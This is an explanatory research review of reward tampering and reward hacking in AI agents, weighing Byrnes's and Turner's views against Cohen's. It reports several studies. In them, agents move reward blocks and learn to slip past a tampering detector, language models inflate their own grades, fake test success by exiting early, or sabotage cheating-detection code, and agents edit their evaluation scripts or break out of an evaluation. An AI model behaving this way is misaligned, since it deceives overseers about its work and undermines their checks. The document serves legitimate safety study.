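Judging outcomes by the present reward function does not stop input tampering. The chess agent could still alter the chessboard program so that it reports a win. In the grid, the agent can predict that four fake diamonds will fill its view, and its present function scores that view at 4. Ring and Orseau argue that Schmidhuber's machine would also still use the delusion box. A designer worried about both kinds of tampering therefore has to combine this remedy with a reward that does not treat the latest observation as necessarily accurate.

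### What the analysis assumes

These results show what would benefit an agent that optimizes its observed reward. They don't show whether any particular system has noticed the opportunity or is trying to take it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally distinguishes incentives from intentions. An incentive to control something exists if the best policies would benefit from controlling it, while an intention depends on why the agent chose its policy. Researchers disagree about whether trained agents pursue reward at all.

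The analysis also assumes that the agent acts in the same place where the reward function computes its reward. If a company trains its robot in a simulator and computes no rewards after the sale, the robot gains no reward by covering the lens in a customer's dining room. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over in some form to agents that learn from stored data, but they leave the details to later work.

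Some of Everitt and colleagues' conclusions depend on the reward function affecting the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can inspect the function, an agent might gain by rewriting it to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also leave aside gaming, in which an agent exploits a flawed reward function without changing it, so an agent with no reason to tamper could still go in circles to collect reward.

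Engineers can also try to remove the opportunity to tamper by isolating or encrypting the reward process. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses.

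## Would an agent that could tamper with its reward want to?

A capable agent may be able to get past the defenses engineers build around its reward, but the ability to tamper does not give it a motive. Most adults could find someone to sell them heroin, and most believe the drug feels extremely good, yet few go looking for it.

Whether an agent would tamper depends on how it chooses its plans. An agent that picks the plan with the most predicted reward, and that considers every explanation of where its reward comes from, would probably tamper. An agent that picks the plans its past rewards have taught it to favor may give little weight to the reward signal itself. People mostly pursue what they have learned to like, although they sometimes change their own rewards on purpose.

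### Expecting relief is not a choice

In the worked example of placebo relief, a person who expects pain of 30 out of 100 feels 45 instead of 60. If she could make herself expect 0, she would feel only 30, but her expectations depend on evidence, such as a doctor's word or her memory of earlier treatments.

Open-label placebo trials test how strict this limit is. Doctors give patients inert pills and tell them that the pills are inert. If relief required the false belief that the pills contain a drug, these patients should get no relief from them.

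In 2010 Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues ran one of the best-known trials of placebos given openly, in patients with irritable bowel syndrome. After three weeks, patients who took pills they knew were inert reported more improvement than patients who had similar contact with the staff but no pills. Researchers have since run dozens of such trials, and meta-analyses that pool the results find a small to moderate average benefit. Almost all of it is in symptoms that patients rate themselves, and objective measures barely change.

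Patients in all these trials also knew whether they got a pill, a problem that better funding would not fix. Disappointment may have worsened the ratings of those who got none, and those who got one may have wanted to please the staff. Many of the trials were small and short, and they attracted volunteers already curious about placebos.

Even if the benefit is real, it does not show that people can choose their expectations. The doctors usually explain that placebos have helped other patients and that the body may respond automatically, which gives patients a reason to expect relief. A lifetime of taking pills and then feeling better could also produce a conditioned response that needs no conscious belief. So patients can expect relief without being deceived, but the expectation apparently still needs some support from experience or from other people.

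### Changing one's own reward on purpose

People who want to change how they feel can act on the body or the senses instead. Morphine acts on the same receptors as the brain's own opioids, so it relieves pain whatever the patient expects. Burn patients who wear a virtual reality headset while nurses change their dressings tend to report less pain, although they know the scene is artificial. The headset probably distracts them from the wound, which it does not change.

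Some people deliberately make a future reward smaller by taking drugs for alcohol dependence. Disulfiram blocks an enzyme that breaks down a toxic product of alcohol, so anyone who drinks while taking it soon feels flushed and sick. Naltrexone blocks opioid receptors, as naloxone does, and makes drinking less pleasant. Disulfiram adds an unpleasant signal from the body, while naltrexone is closer to reducing a reward circuit's response.

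Much of disulfiram's effect comes from expectation. Drinkers who know they have taken it avoid alcohol, so they may never experience the sickness that drinking on it can cause. In blinded trials it has done little better than a placebo, probably because patients in both groups fear that a drink will make them sick. The reaction can occur up to about two weeks after the last dose, so someone who wants to drink on Friday can't avoid it by skipping Friday's pill. Naltrexone tablets wear off within a few days.

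A drinker who takes disulfiram may still be pursuing reward, expecting more of it overall from her health, job and family if she stops drinking. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (Byrnes, 2021) gives a clearer case of someone who cares about more than future reward. Byrnes writes that he would not mind if his taste in ice cream changed from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his hypothalamus and brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children. He judges that change by what he loves now, much as Schmidhuber's agent judges the future with its present reward function.

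Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026) applies the same distinction to machines. An AI system could want to obey the law without wanting to have that desire. Byrnes thinks the two will usually go together, because an agent that wants to obey the law can see that keeping this desire will help it do so. He suspects that when people have one without the other, the cause is mostly pride or shame about how others see them, as when a drinker is ashamed of wanting a drink. An AI system with such a conflict would have a reason to edit its own motivation. If it could not change its code, it might still steer its own learning by choosing what to think about.

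### What a planning agent pursues

Byrnes's main argument concerns model-based RL, in which an agent learns a model of its world and uses it to plan. He assumes that the agent can't use its reward function to evaluate hypothetical plans and observes the reward only when something happens. The agent must therefore score plans with its own learned estimates. Byrnes calls these estimates desires, his word for anything inside an agent that makes it do one thing instead of another when it could do either.

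A separate rule keeps changing the desires to match the rewards. Suppose an agent gives dinner at a certain restaurant a score of 10, but the meal brings a reward of −5. The rule lowers the score by some fraction of the 15-point gap. The rule has no information about restaurants, so it adjusts whichever concepts were active in the agent's thinking at the time. The agent and the rule together tend to increase reward, but the agent itself plans for good dinners.

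Byrnes says he has never taken cocaine and is confident it would produce very intense feelings, but that the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. On his account, the learned predictors that score his plans change a great deal after direct experience and very little after reading about someone else's. This would explain why people become addicted to cocaine by using it rather than by reading about it. An agent's world model can accurately predict that a plan would bring a large reward without making the plan attractive to the agent.

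*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives a different reason for thinking that a rational agent would leave its reward alone. It compares manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. This protects an agent only if its learning treats the signal as evidence. Many drug users know where their pleasure comes from and still crave it. The paper also notes that learning fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if healthy eating is what matters but the signal tracks sugar intake.

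### Weak and strong desires for reward

Byrnes distinguishes between weak and strong desires for reward itself. An agent with the weak desire wants more reward, other things being equal, while an agent with the strong desire cares only about getting more reward. If the wish to feel good is roughly a desire for reward, almost everyone has the weak desire but almost nobody has the strong one.

Either desire requires the agent to have a concept of its own reward, and the updating rule must then credit that concept for something good. Byrnes thinks the strong desire is easy to avoid, because the rule only has to credit something else once. The weak desire is much harder to rule out, but he gives three reasons why it might not form or might stay small.

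Timing is one reason an agent might not come to want the reward signal itself. If credit goes mainly to concepts that were active just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal arrives slightly too late to get much credit.

Another is that an early predictor can block a later one. A child learns that eating candy predicts a reward. Years later she learns that nerve signals in her brain predict it too, but the reward no longer surprises her, so she learns little association between the signals and the reward. The Rescorla-Wagner model shows how large this effect could be. With a learning rate of 0.2, twenty pieces of candy bring the association between candy and reward to 0.99 out of 1. If she then starts to think about the nerve signals every time she eats candy, the association between that thought and reward grows by less than 0.01. If she had thought about the signals from the beginning,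 each association would have ended up near 0.5.

Byrnes's last reason is that learning may favor some kinds of concept over others. Rats easily learn to associate a sound with a shock or a taste with nausea, but not a sound with nausea or a taste with a shock. A brain may similarly credit a reward to a simple sight or taste more easily than to an abstract idea such as "my reward signal".

Blocking works only while the old predictions are accurate. If an agent happens to find a way to tamper that brings more reward than anything before, the surprise is large and the rule credits whatever the agent was doing. Byrnes's reasons are therefore strongest for an agent that has not yet tried tampering. He still advises against controlling a robot with a literal reward button, although he thinks the robot might or might not want to take it.

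Byrnes's later writing is gloomier. In *The technical alignment problem* he points out that a desire for reward itself fits any history of rewards, whatever the designer meant to teach, and that punishing an agent for lying is hard to distinguish from punishing it for getting caught. He also argues that if the agent's predictions became perfectly accurate, it would rate a plan to hack its own reward very highly and carry it out. If they don't, the agent wants something other than what the reward function rewards, which is also a failure. He concludes that designers should want some accurate predictions never to form, especially the prediction that hacking would bring high reward.

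He also wrote *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?*, a debate with himself about reward functions that depend only on an agent's outward behavior and the state of the world. The pessimist in the debate expects the agent to want reward itself, or to force people to provide it. Byrnes now believes that such reward functions always produce dangerously misaligned agents, so his argument that agents pursue learned desires does not show that they would be safe.

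### Turner's claim that reward need not be the goal

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, made a related argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) about methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly, without a planning model. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating it than eat the pizza without the reward.

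Turner argues that ordinary training is unlikely to produce an agent that wants to tamper with its reward. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing information about trash and cans at that moment, so the reward strengthens the parts of the network that recognize trash and pick it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, nothing in its training has made it want to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to keep pressing it instead of putting trash away.

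Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek it, because training selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their aim.

Some RL algorithms provably find the plan with the highest reward. Turner notes that such an algorithm would make an agent cross the world for a very rewarding drug. But the proofs typically require the agent to try everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

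He concedes that people are the best evidence against his view. Some people value reward strongly, and many seem to value it weakly. He guesses that most would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza, unless they were very hungry.

Turner has since given up one part of his argument, the assumption that an agent learns about reward only after other motives have formed, as children do. Language models are trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from training. The pseudonymous writer Gwern disputes more of Turner's argument. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern argues that reward is the goal for a broad range of RL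 algorithms.

### The case that advanced agents will intervene

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach the opposite conclusion about an idealized agent that uses its observations to work out what its goal is. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward.

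The agent could explain its reward as either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Ordinary experience fits both explanations, but the agent can test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows a different number. If the reward becomes 1, it can't be the number on the box. No observation can refute the camera explanation, because the camera's reading does determine the reward.

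Testing this explanation can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks it's unlikely. Suppose the agent earns 0.4 per step by improving the world, has 1,000 steps left, and gives the camera explanation a probability of only 1%. Running the test means giving up one step's reward, or 0.4. If the explanation is right, the agent gains an extra 0.6 on each remaining step, so the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 6. With 50 steps left, the expected gain is only 0.3 and the test isn't worthwhile. An agent that cares about a long future therefore has more reason to look for ways to tamper.

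After the test, the agent would want to keep the card in place and stop anyone from removing it. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford news release about the paper, reports the conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would outcompete people for resources such as energy.

Cohen's answer to agents like Turner's robot is that a capable agent would test which goal brings reward. Suppose an agent learns a video game in which the star it must reach is always on the right, and then meets a level with the star on the left. It could go to the star or go right. Cohen says that a capable agent would try the more plausible goal, see whether a reward follows and change its behavior accordingly. He considers an agent that stays certain it should go right bad at testing hypotheses, and he expects this to limit what it can do. He accepts that an agent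 can't run the test if it no longer receives rewards after training.

He also thinks the comparison with evolution is weak. Evolution is slow and acts only on what really happens to people. Sperm banks have existed too briefly for natural selection to make people keen to donate. An RL algorithm with a learned world model can train an agent in imagined situations, so it could prepare it for opportunities it has never encountered.

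### Where the two sides part

This last point about imaginary training is probably the most important disagreement, because the result depends on how the imagined situation is scored. Suppose an agent's world model predicts that a card over the camera will bring a reward of 1. If the training algorithm treats that predicted 1 as a real reward, the agent becomes more inclined to cover the camera before it has ever done so. Engineers can also build an algorithm that scores the scene with desires the agent acquired from real tasks, in which case the plan may stay as unappealing as cocaine is to Byrnes.

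Byrnes and Turner's argument depends on the agent choosing its plans based on learned desires, not predictions of the reward signal. The agent must also acquire other desires before it learns to value reward, and must not discover by accident how good tampering is.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent considers the camera explanation, has no strong built-in bias against it, and plans under uncertainty to maximize reward. They also assume that the agent loses little by testing that explanation, has actions that let it interfere with its reward, and can defeat people who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* compares trying to stop such an agent to playing Go against AlphaGo. Cohen's proposals for safer agents break one of these assumptions, for instance by making the agent maximize only the next few rewards.

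### What would tell the views apart

Turner's definition suggests a direct experiment in which a trained agent chooses between reward without the task and the task without reward. Turner has since proposed a threshold for counting an agent as a reward optimizer. After standard training, with no instruction to seek reward, the agent would have to choose reward without the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also try to influence the reward signal itself. Cheating on a test would not count, because an agent that only wanted to pass the test would do the same.

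An agent that seized its reward button would not necessarily want reward, because it might do so to stop people from changing its aims. Researchers would need to see what the agent did next. An agent that wanted reward would hold the button down, while one protecting its aims might only keep people away from it.

The views also differ on when deliberate tampering should begin. If Byrnes and Turner are right, it should usually begin after the agent has tampered by accident and received a large reward. If Cohen is right, a capable agent should run small experiments on its reward channel before any such accident, and run them more often when it has more time left to benefit.

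Another experiment could train two copies of a planning agent on the same tasks, showing one its reward counter from the beginning and the other only after it had learned to predict its rewards well. If predictors learned early block later ones, the first copy should favor the counter more than the second does when the counter no longer tracks success at the task. If both copies behave like Cohen's agent, both should test the counter, because neither copy's training rules out the possibility that reward depends on it.

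Language models complicate this experiment because they learn about reward from text before they are trained on any task. Researchers would have to remove that material from the training text, which is expensive and hard to do completely. Cohen's claim applies only to agents at least as good as people at forming and testing hypotheses, so negative results from today's agents would not refute it.

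## What have trained AI systems done to the signals that score them?

Researchers have trained many AI systems that could alter the signal that scored them, and many of those systems corrupted it. In nearly every case, the shortcut was similar to what the system was already doing, and training then strengthened it. Tampering mostly stopped when engineers put the scorer where the system could not alter it. Gaming, in which a system exploits a scorer that works as built, has been harder to stop.

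How the behavior arose matters as much as how often it occurred. When training rewards a corrupted signal, the result is mainly evidence about the learning algorithm. When researchers script an attack, they learn only that the attack works. Unprompted tampering during an ordinary task is better evidence of what such systems tend to do.

### A hand in front of the camera

In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgments instead of a hand-written reward. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one in each pair. The system then built a reward function that explained the person's choices and trained the robot on it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot learned a backflip from about 900 bits of feedback. Giving the feedback took a person less than an hour, while the robot gained about 70 hours of experience.

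A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera. This made it look as if the robot was holding the object, and the evaluators approved. The engineers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

This was a mild form of input tampering, because the hand made the picture an unreliable record of the grasp, much as the photograph did for the dinner table. The case borders on gaming, since moving the hand was part of the task and the camera worked normally. Nothing suggests that the robot had any notion of a camera, and training strengthened whichever arm positions people liked.

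### Reward stored in movable blocks

Most simulators deliver reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 3D world without this protection, where the reward is stored as the distance between two blocks. An agent can change the reward it receives by pushing, carrying or throwing the blocks. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, because the simulator puts that block back in place at every step, but moving the other corrupts all later readings.

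In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of agent on a main task of collecting apples. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. The best plan was to gather the small apples, stand on a sensor that opened the door and then take the large one. They counted an episode as tampering if the signal an agent received ever differed from the true signal by more than 10.

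| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| RL with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is the rate of accidental bumps. The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks, carried them to new places and ignored the apples.

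The detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering. It subtracted a penalty from the reward and ended the episode when it estimated the probability of tampering at over 50%. It missed no tampering by an ordinary agent that had never trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. Adding more and more rules against a robot's tricks with a photograph would probably have a similar result.

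The approval agents learned from a supervisor who scored each action on its overall merit, including its long-term consequences, and they tried to maximize only the next score. They threw a block if they met one on the way to an apple, then went back to collecting apples, but they did not seek out blocks. Maximizing only the next score reduced tampering without ending it. Cohen's proposal to make agents maximize only the next few rewards relies on the same effect.

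In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its own policy at each step, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. It learns only from the answer. Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for reaching toward an apple and 0 for grabbing a block, but grabbing a block also adds 100 to whatever score the agent receives. An ordinary learner gets 1 for the apple and 100 for the block, so it learns to grab blocks. With decoupling, the agent gets the extra 100 whenever it grabs a block, whichever action it asked about. The bonus is therefore the same on average for both questions, and reaching for the apple still scores 1 more than grabbing the block.

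The agent receives δ(s, k) + c, where δ(s, k) is the supervisor's score for action k in situation s and c is the corruption. The expected effect of c on the learning update is zero because c does not depend on k. This proof fails if an agent can raise the scores for some actions more than for others, as it might by flattering a human supervisor about one kind of action. The supervisor in the experiment was a network already trained on the true reward, and it probably judged actions better than a person could.

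The agents learned all of this tampering during training. They could disturb the blocks by chance while exploring, and moving the blocks earned far more reward than apples did. Byrnes and Turner would predict this sequence. The agents had no learned model of the world to plan with, so the experiment could not test Cohen's claim that a capable agent would look for such opportunities in advance.

### A need that the agent can reset

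*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tests input tampering by giving an agent something like hunger. In a small grid world, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for which it earns a reward of up to 1. It also has three needs, which it can relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and rises slowly. The agent's drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and at each step the agent earns a reward equal to the fall in D.

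The total reward from reducing the drive D can't exceed its starting value, 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, because any rise in D subtracts as much reward as an equal fall adds. Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards of this kind as a safer target, since an agent gains little from extreme behavior.

Metoyer then gave the agent an action that sets all three needs to zero. Using it at the start gives a reward of 0.75, and using it again immediately gives none. If the agent waits for the needs to grow, it loses as much reward during the wait as the next reset returns. Finishing the task earns a separate reward, so the best plan is to reset once or twice and then reach the goal. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a plan that finished the task and earned more than 0.75.

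The trained agents did not find it. They learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it. Agents with the reset action were still acting almost at random at the end of training. In one setup, agents with no needs solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that could reset their needs solved it in 1 of 20. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, agents solved the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they solved it in only 3 of 20.

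These agents failed at a task that their reward still favored. An ideal maximizer would have tampered briefly and then completed the task, but a real learning algorithm did much worse, perhaps because the reset was one action away while the goal took a median of 17 steps even by the shortest route. An incentive analysis can therefore understate the damage from a tampering opportunity as well as overstate it.

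Metoyer also saw gaming, and treated it separately. Some agents without the reset action learned to drop the key and pick it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. In one setting these agents averaged a total of −0.94, far less than they would have earned by finishing, because their other two needs grew meanwhile. The grid worlds are small, Metoyer used only one learning algorithm, and 9 of the 23 preregistered hypotheses did not hold up, but the difference between 2 and 71 runs is too large for chance to explain.

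Nothing in the grid world played the part of the mouse's gut by checking whether a need had really been met.

### True reward rises, then falls

Companies also train language models with learned reward functions. People compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates what people want, and training can exploit its errors.

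Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this exploitation grows. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.

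They then optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In RL, the language model itself is trained to score higher on the proxy. The gold model scored the answers throughout, so the team could see where the proxy scores differed from the gold scores.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of the optimized system's answers have moved from those of the original system. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score R follows

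R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for RL.

R is 0 at the start. The constant α determines how quickly the answers improve at first, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors offset the gains. Both are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. The RL formula does not hold very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

Optimization should stop where the gold score peaks, which is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the score returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For RL, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, then falls to 0.8 at d = 4 and 0 at d = 5, while the proxy score keeps rising.

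Noise in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise of the same variance, and both follow normal distributions, the true reward still rises, on average by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

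Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalizing divergence had only the same effect as stopping early. The team tested just two sizes of language model, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both.

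This is gaming, because the reward model receives the real text and scores it as it learned to, and nothing interferes with either. Gao and colleagues did not think their systems could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and they warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can. Their gold model, which stands in for people, also lacks some human weaknesses, such as approving an answer that only looks right.

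Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback should help. If a company does this in k rounds, each covering an equal part of the distance d, the RL formula gains a term β d log k. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and it assumes the constants stay the same from round to round. In Byrnes's model of the brain, overrides play a similar role for the learned predictors.

### What later work changed

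Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits these methods when the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred replaces the gold score. Removing the separate reward model therefore does not remove the problem, because the errors come from learning a preference from limited data.

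Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one for the best gain that training can achieve. It is roughly

σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain can't exceed what K allows, and it also can't exceed what M comparisons reveal.

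The logarithm appears because the best of m random draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log m) above the average when m is large. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so even a method that used the data perfectly could do little better than pick the best of those answers that fit the prompt.

More data therefore helps surprisingly little. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about 40%. Under the rule, the divergence K should grow in step with log(pM), so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Optimizing further risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

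To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted form explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so this result alone doesn't settle which form is right, although the predicted form fit better for the larger proxies. Both fit far better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. The team selected and reweighted answers from an existing model. They did not train a new policy, which could move further from the reward model's training data.

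### Models that grade their own work

A language model can also write its own score, something Byrnes thinks brains mostly avoid. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first released in November 2025, Africa and Ting (2026) tried this on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

Africa and Ting trained the models under three conditions to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. In the Control condition, the reward was an outside measure of whether the answer was right. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the Selfgrade condition, the grade was the reward. The Honest and Selfgrade models received identical instructions, so any difference between them must come from the link between grade and reward.

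On summaries, the Llama model in the Selfgrade condition soon earned a reward of about 0.95, but its measured accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. On film reviews, inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75% of the answers right, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do the task.

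The 0.37 gap between the Selfgrade and Honest conditions is the better measure of tampering. The 0.55 may not be pure overconfidence either, because the outside measure for summaries counts word overlap with a reference summary. It would give a good summary in different words a low score, even though the model would be right to grade it highly.

Africa and Ting prove that inflating the grade always earns more than grading honestly. An honest answer earns at most some r below 1, while a grade of 1 always earns 1, so the agent loses at least 1 − r by being honest even once. The proof is simple because the experiment gives the agent complete control of its reward input. Misreporting the grade is the most basic form of input tampering. Nobody told the models to inflate their grades, but training directly rewarded them for it.

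The Honest result suggests an easy remedy, which is to let models grade themselves without basing their reward on the grade. Africa and Ting doubt that this will be enough for more capable models. A model that knows its self-assigned grade influences whether a company deploys it could have a reason to inflate that grade even when its reward doesn't depend on it.

### From flattery to rewriting the scorer

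*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether easy forms of gaming lead to more serious ones. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly blatant ways. In an early task it could please users by agreeing with their politics, and in a later one it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then put the model in a new situation where it could edit the code that computed its reward.

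The model rewrote its reward code in well under 1% of attempts, although its training had never rewarded it for doing so. Its habit of exploiting how it was scored had carried over from flattery (gaming) to altering the checklist (input tampering) and then to rewriting the code (reward-function tampering). Training the model not to exploit the early tasks made this rewriting rarer but did not eliminate it.

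In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used real coding tasks from the company's own training and chose ones they knew a model could cheat on. They also told the model about the cheats beforehand, in training documents or in its instructions, and it learned to cheat. One method was to end a program early with the code that signals success, so that the tests never ran. This is input tampering, because the model gives the scorer a false report without changing the scorer itself.

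At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misbehavior, even though the model kept cheating. The researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, and training reinforced the cheating, but nobody trained the model to sabotage code.

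Studies like these make tampering easy so that researchers can watch it develop. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes an RL testbed in which a language model can write to the program that evaluates it. According to the paper, companies don't typically set up coding systems this way, and restricting the model's permissions would generally be simpler than changing its internal representations. Rates of tampering in such a testbed don't show how often it happens elsewhere.

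### Agents that edit the evaluation unasked

Some software agents can access their own scoring program because it sits in the same folder as the code they are improving. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation. An agent tries to improve a machine-learning system that predicts credit risk, classifies images or judges the sentiment of a sentence. It can cheat by editing the scoring program, which is tampering, or by training on the held-out test data, which is gaming because the scoring program still works as built.

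When nothing was protected, a scripted attacker tampered with the evaluation and used the test data in every episode. Computing the score with a clean copy of the evaluation program, stored outside the agent's folder, stopped the tampering but not the use of test data. Blocking access to the test data stopped its use but not the tampering. Using the two defenses together stopped both.

In the unscripted runs, small language models (TinyLlama and a version of Qwen) were told to improve the score, with no suggestion of cheating. They edited the evaluation program in half of the episodes but never edited the test data. When the edited program was used for scoring, the reported scores were often well above the true ones. Using the clean copy instead kept all of the edits from affecting the score, but the median run took 25% to 31% longer.

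The figure of one half should be read with caution because Atinafu and Cohen count any change to the evaluation program as an attempt, including one that an agent might make by mistake. The rate was also the same for both language models, and each total combines two types of agent in equal numbers. One type may have edited the program every time and the other never. If so, the result would reflect how the agents were set up more than a general tendency. The score was not used as a training reward, so reinforcement within the experiment could not have taught the agents to inflate it.

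More capable agents have caused a similar problem for people who measure their abilities. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR reported a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Cheating on a test can be gaming, such as finding a leaked answer, or tampering, such as interfering with the scoring, and a time horizon doesn't distinguish the two.

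METR concluded in August 2026 that a group of agents that had broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scorer worked. Cohen would expect this of a capable agent, but an agent whose only goal was to pass the evaluation would also focus on the scorer.

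## Which designs feed a learned world model into a hand-coded reward?

An engineer can store a scoring program where an agent can't edit it, but the program still needs information about the world. If that information comes straight from a camera, a photograph in front of the lens can falsify it. Several designs instead get the information from a component that learns, such as the agent's world model, and use a short hand-written rule to turn it into a reward.

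The main difference between the designs is who trains the learned part, which matters because it determines whether the pursuit of reward can corrupt that part. Engineers have built and tested reward machines and rewards based on a language model's internal features. The other designs exist as mathematics, partly built architectures or accounts of the brain. The best reason for using any of these designs is that simple rules can't detect some important facts, such as a danger out of sight.

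### Scoring a model of the world

Bill Hibbard's proposal starts with his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from his mental model. A film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs, because he knows that films are make-believe. *Model-based Utility Functions* turns this into a calculation with two steps:

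1. The agent finds the program q that best explains h, its history of actions and observations. This is the program with the highest value of P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length, so shorter explanations have an advantage.
2. The agent scores the history as u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z), where z stands for a possible sequence of hidden states. The score is an average over everything that might be going on out of sight, weighted by probability.

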